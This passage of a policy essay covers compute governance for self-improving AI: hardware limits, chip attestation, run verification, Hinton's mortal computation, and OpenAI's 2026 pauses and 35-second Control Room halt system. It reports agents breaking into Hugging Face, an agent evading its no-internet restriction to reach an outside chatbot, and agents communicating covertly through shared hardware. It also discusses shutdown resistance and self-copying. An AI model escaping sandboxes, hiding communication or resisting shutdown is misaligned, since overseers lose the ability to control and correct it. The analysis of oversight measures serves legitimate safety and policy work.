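All these plans are easier to enforce if advanced AI needs specialised data-centre chips, because those chips have few makers and few large buyers. Commodity hardware, such as ordinary CPUs and gaming GPUs, is spread among hundreds of millions of owners, with a large second-hand market and no complete record of who owns it.

A better algorithm could make the difference between GPUs and CPUs less useful to regulators. In 2019, researchers at Rice University introduced SLIDE, a training method that uses a quick lookup to find the few parts of a network likely to respond to each input, and skips the rest. On a suitable task, a 44-core CPU using SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100 GPU. Later work with Intel raised that to as much as 7 times. But the V100 is now several generations old, and SLIDE needs networks in which most units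 stay inactive. Developers of leading models have not adopted the method, although they adopted the transformer within a few years.

SLIDE is weak evidence that CPUs could replace GPUs, but it shows that a chip's advantage depends on the algorithm. Hooker's hardware lottery helps regulators because researchers have spent years developing methods that suit GPUs and TPUs, so limiting those chips limits the methods that work best today. But a shortage would give human and AI researchers more reason to look for methods that suit other hardware.

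Even with a suitable algorithm, scattered machines have to communicate. A full update to a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is about two terabytes. Sending it from one machine takes under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but almost two days on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often and to compress them, and large companies can already spread a training run over several data centres, though training a leading model on millions of home computers remains much harder. A regulator who counts chips by building could underestimate a run spread over several sites, so the law should count the whole run, wherever it takes place.

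Small experiments and copies of a model doing research don't need such closely connected chips. A thousand of either can run in a thousand different locations. These parts of self-improvement, which a threshold already misses, are also the easiest to spread out.

Specialisation could also help regulators because a company that buys separate chips for training and inference reveals something about its plans, which a company buying general-purpose chips does not. Jalapeño can run AI systems that do research but can't train the models they propose, so a limit on training-capable chips would restrict experiments while leaving plenty of capacity for customers. Fixed-function chips would be even safer, since they can't run a successor model at all. But the limit would work only if inference chips couldn't be used for training, and a chip may turn out to be usable for purposes its maker didn't intend.

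Limits based on a chip's specification also influence what companies build. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links to comply with US export rules from 2022. The US government tightened those rules in 2023.

### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors could learn more if the chips provided evidence. The simplest feature reports roughly where a chip is. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip, and a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with the key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server (300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2). A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The method only works if nobody can extract the key.

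Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates the location of its chips. The company has opposed any feature that would let someone else switch its chips off. Location data helps with enforcing export controls, but it doesn't show whether a chip in an approved data centre is being used to develop the next model.

Reporting a chip's use is harder. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a signed fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the results matched. If 5% of the record were false, checking 60 random parts would reveal a false part about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), however long the run was. But different chips round numbers differently, so inspectors would have to allow for small mismatches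 or use exactly the same hardware and software.

This method could verify the size of a training run, but it would not be enough to verify a cap on AI research, because an agent that writes training code and an agent that writes a customer's website may use the same model on the same chip. The two differ only in the text they process, and companies would not want inspectors to read all of it. Chip-based reports are therefore better suited to a cap on total compute than to California's cap on the share of compute that AI researchers use.

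Nearly all of this is still a proposal or a prototype. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with industry to develop verification technology, set up hardware for testing it and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests prizes and research programmes, which governments usually fund when a technology isn't ready to be used to enforce a law.

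Chips already in use are a further difficulty because they lack the necessary features. If every new chip had those features and the world's stock kept tripling each year, older chips would make up a third of the stock after one year and a ninth after two. If a treaty stopped chip production, the entire stock would be older chips. A freeze would therefore have to rely on inspectors, records of electricity use and similar evidence, unless its members first replaced or modified the existing chips.

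### Mortal computation

All these limits assume digital chips, which run the same program the same way on every machine. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative he called mortal computation, because what the system learns is lost when its hardware dies.

A digital chip uses energy to make every circuit behave as a clear 0 or 1. An analogue chip can instead multiply using the physics of its components. If a voltage represents a number and the conductance of a component represents a weight, the current through the component is their product, and currents that meet in one wire add up. This can take very little energy, but no two components are exactly alike. Hinton proposes accepting these differences and letting each device learn weights that suit its own components. The same weights would then work badly on any other device.

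Analog hardware is hard to train because the usual training method needs an exact description of every calculation in the network, which nobody has for such hardware. Hinton proposed that each layer should instead learn to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. He tested this method on small image tasks, and it was slower than the usual one. No leading AI model is trained this way.

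A self-improving AI on mortal hardware, where learned weights work only on the device that learned them, could not copy itself to other devices. A digital model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 16 trillion bits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can send in 160 seconds. A mortal system would have to teach its successor by showing it examples. If each token of text carried 17 bits, roughly the most that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows, sending 16 trillion bits would take almost a trillion tokens, or 30 years at 1,000 tokens a second. The real time might be much shorter, because a student would not need every bit and a teacher could pass on more than its chosen words. But each new device would still have to be taught separately.

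A laboratory therefore could not turn its training cluster into 52,000 copies of a new model overnight. This would also break the growth models' assumption that doubling compute doubles the number of equally good researchers. Better teaching methods could still spread to every device, and cheap, efficient hardware could make up for some of the loss. People have made plenty of scientific progress even though they are also mortal in Hinton's sense.

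The effect on safety is mixed. A mortal system, whose weights work only on the device that learned them, couldn't escape by copying itself to another computer. Thieves couldn't steal it over a network, and destroying the device would destroy what it had learned. But inspectors couldn't test many copies at once, return to an earlier version or study the model on their own machines. A good result on one device would also be weak evidence about the next. If testers needed 3,000 runs to rule out a rare failure in one device, they would need three million for a fleet of 1,000 separately trained devices. Compute thresholds would also need a new unit, because it isn't clear that a current passing through a component counts as a floating-point operation.

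### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

A limit on compute is useful only if somebody can stop the chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI introduced in August. Monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some work stayed on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

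The procedure failed a month later. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search for information without internet access got around its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop did not work and that staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed and tested the restrictions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

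The pause shows that a leading laboratory can stop its most advanced work at short notice and later restart it. It lasted only 11 days, far too short to raise the worry about overhangs after a pause. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, it would have grown by about 7% in that time. The company chose when to stop, what to include and when the problem was solved, and its rivals were free to continue. The episode is therefore a better test of how a laboratory can stop work than of an agreement to stop.

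In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job gets an identification number from the system, called Control Room. A job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
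3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring tool has ordered a stop, the software refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the Control Room system connects all the company's research inference, including what reinforcement learning needs. Checking permissions there makes sense because researchers constantly rewrite their own programs, while relatively few programs run the models. Stopping inference takes up to 35 seconds, because the software temporarily stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails.

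CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job may keep running without the model after the switch is used. Pretraining doesn't need a model to generate text, so refusing to supply output would not by itself stop a pretraining run. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the switch or said how often it has used it. The 35 seconds also begin only after someone decides to stop the job, and in September the delay came before that decision.

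A model running on faster chips produces more output during any delay in monitoring. At 169 tokens a second for one user, the GPU's top speed in the DeepSeek R1 test, a model produces about 6,000 tokens in 35 seconds. At Jalapeño's 700 tokens a second, it produces nearly 25,000 in the same time, and it would produce 6.3 million in two and a half hours. A laboratory that installs faster inference chips therefore needs faster monitoring to keep the same level of control.

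The halt system is only one of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. Engadget reports that this testing found several, including a way for agents to communicate through shared hardware. OpenAI has since fixed them and added checks for attempts at collaboration.

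California's plan would legally require this kind of arrangement. Companies would need a tested way to shut their models down, independent evaluators would check it, and the state could order an immediate shutdown if a company failed to act. Wiblin says the tests would have to cover a model that resists shutdown or has copied itself elsewhere. A halt system can cut off only the chips its owner controls, so it has to work before any copy reaches someone else's chips.
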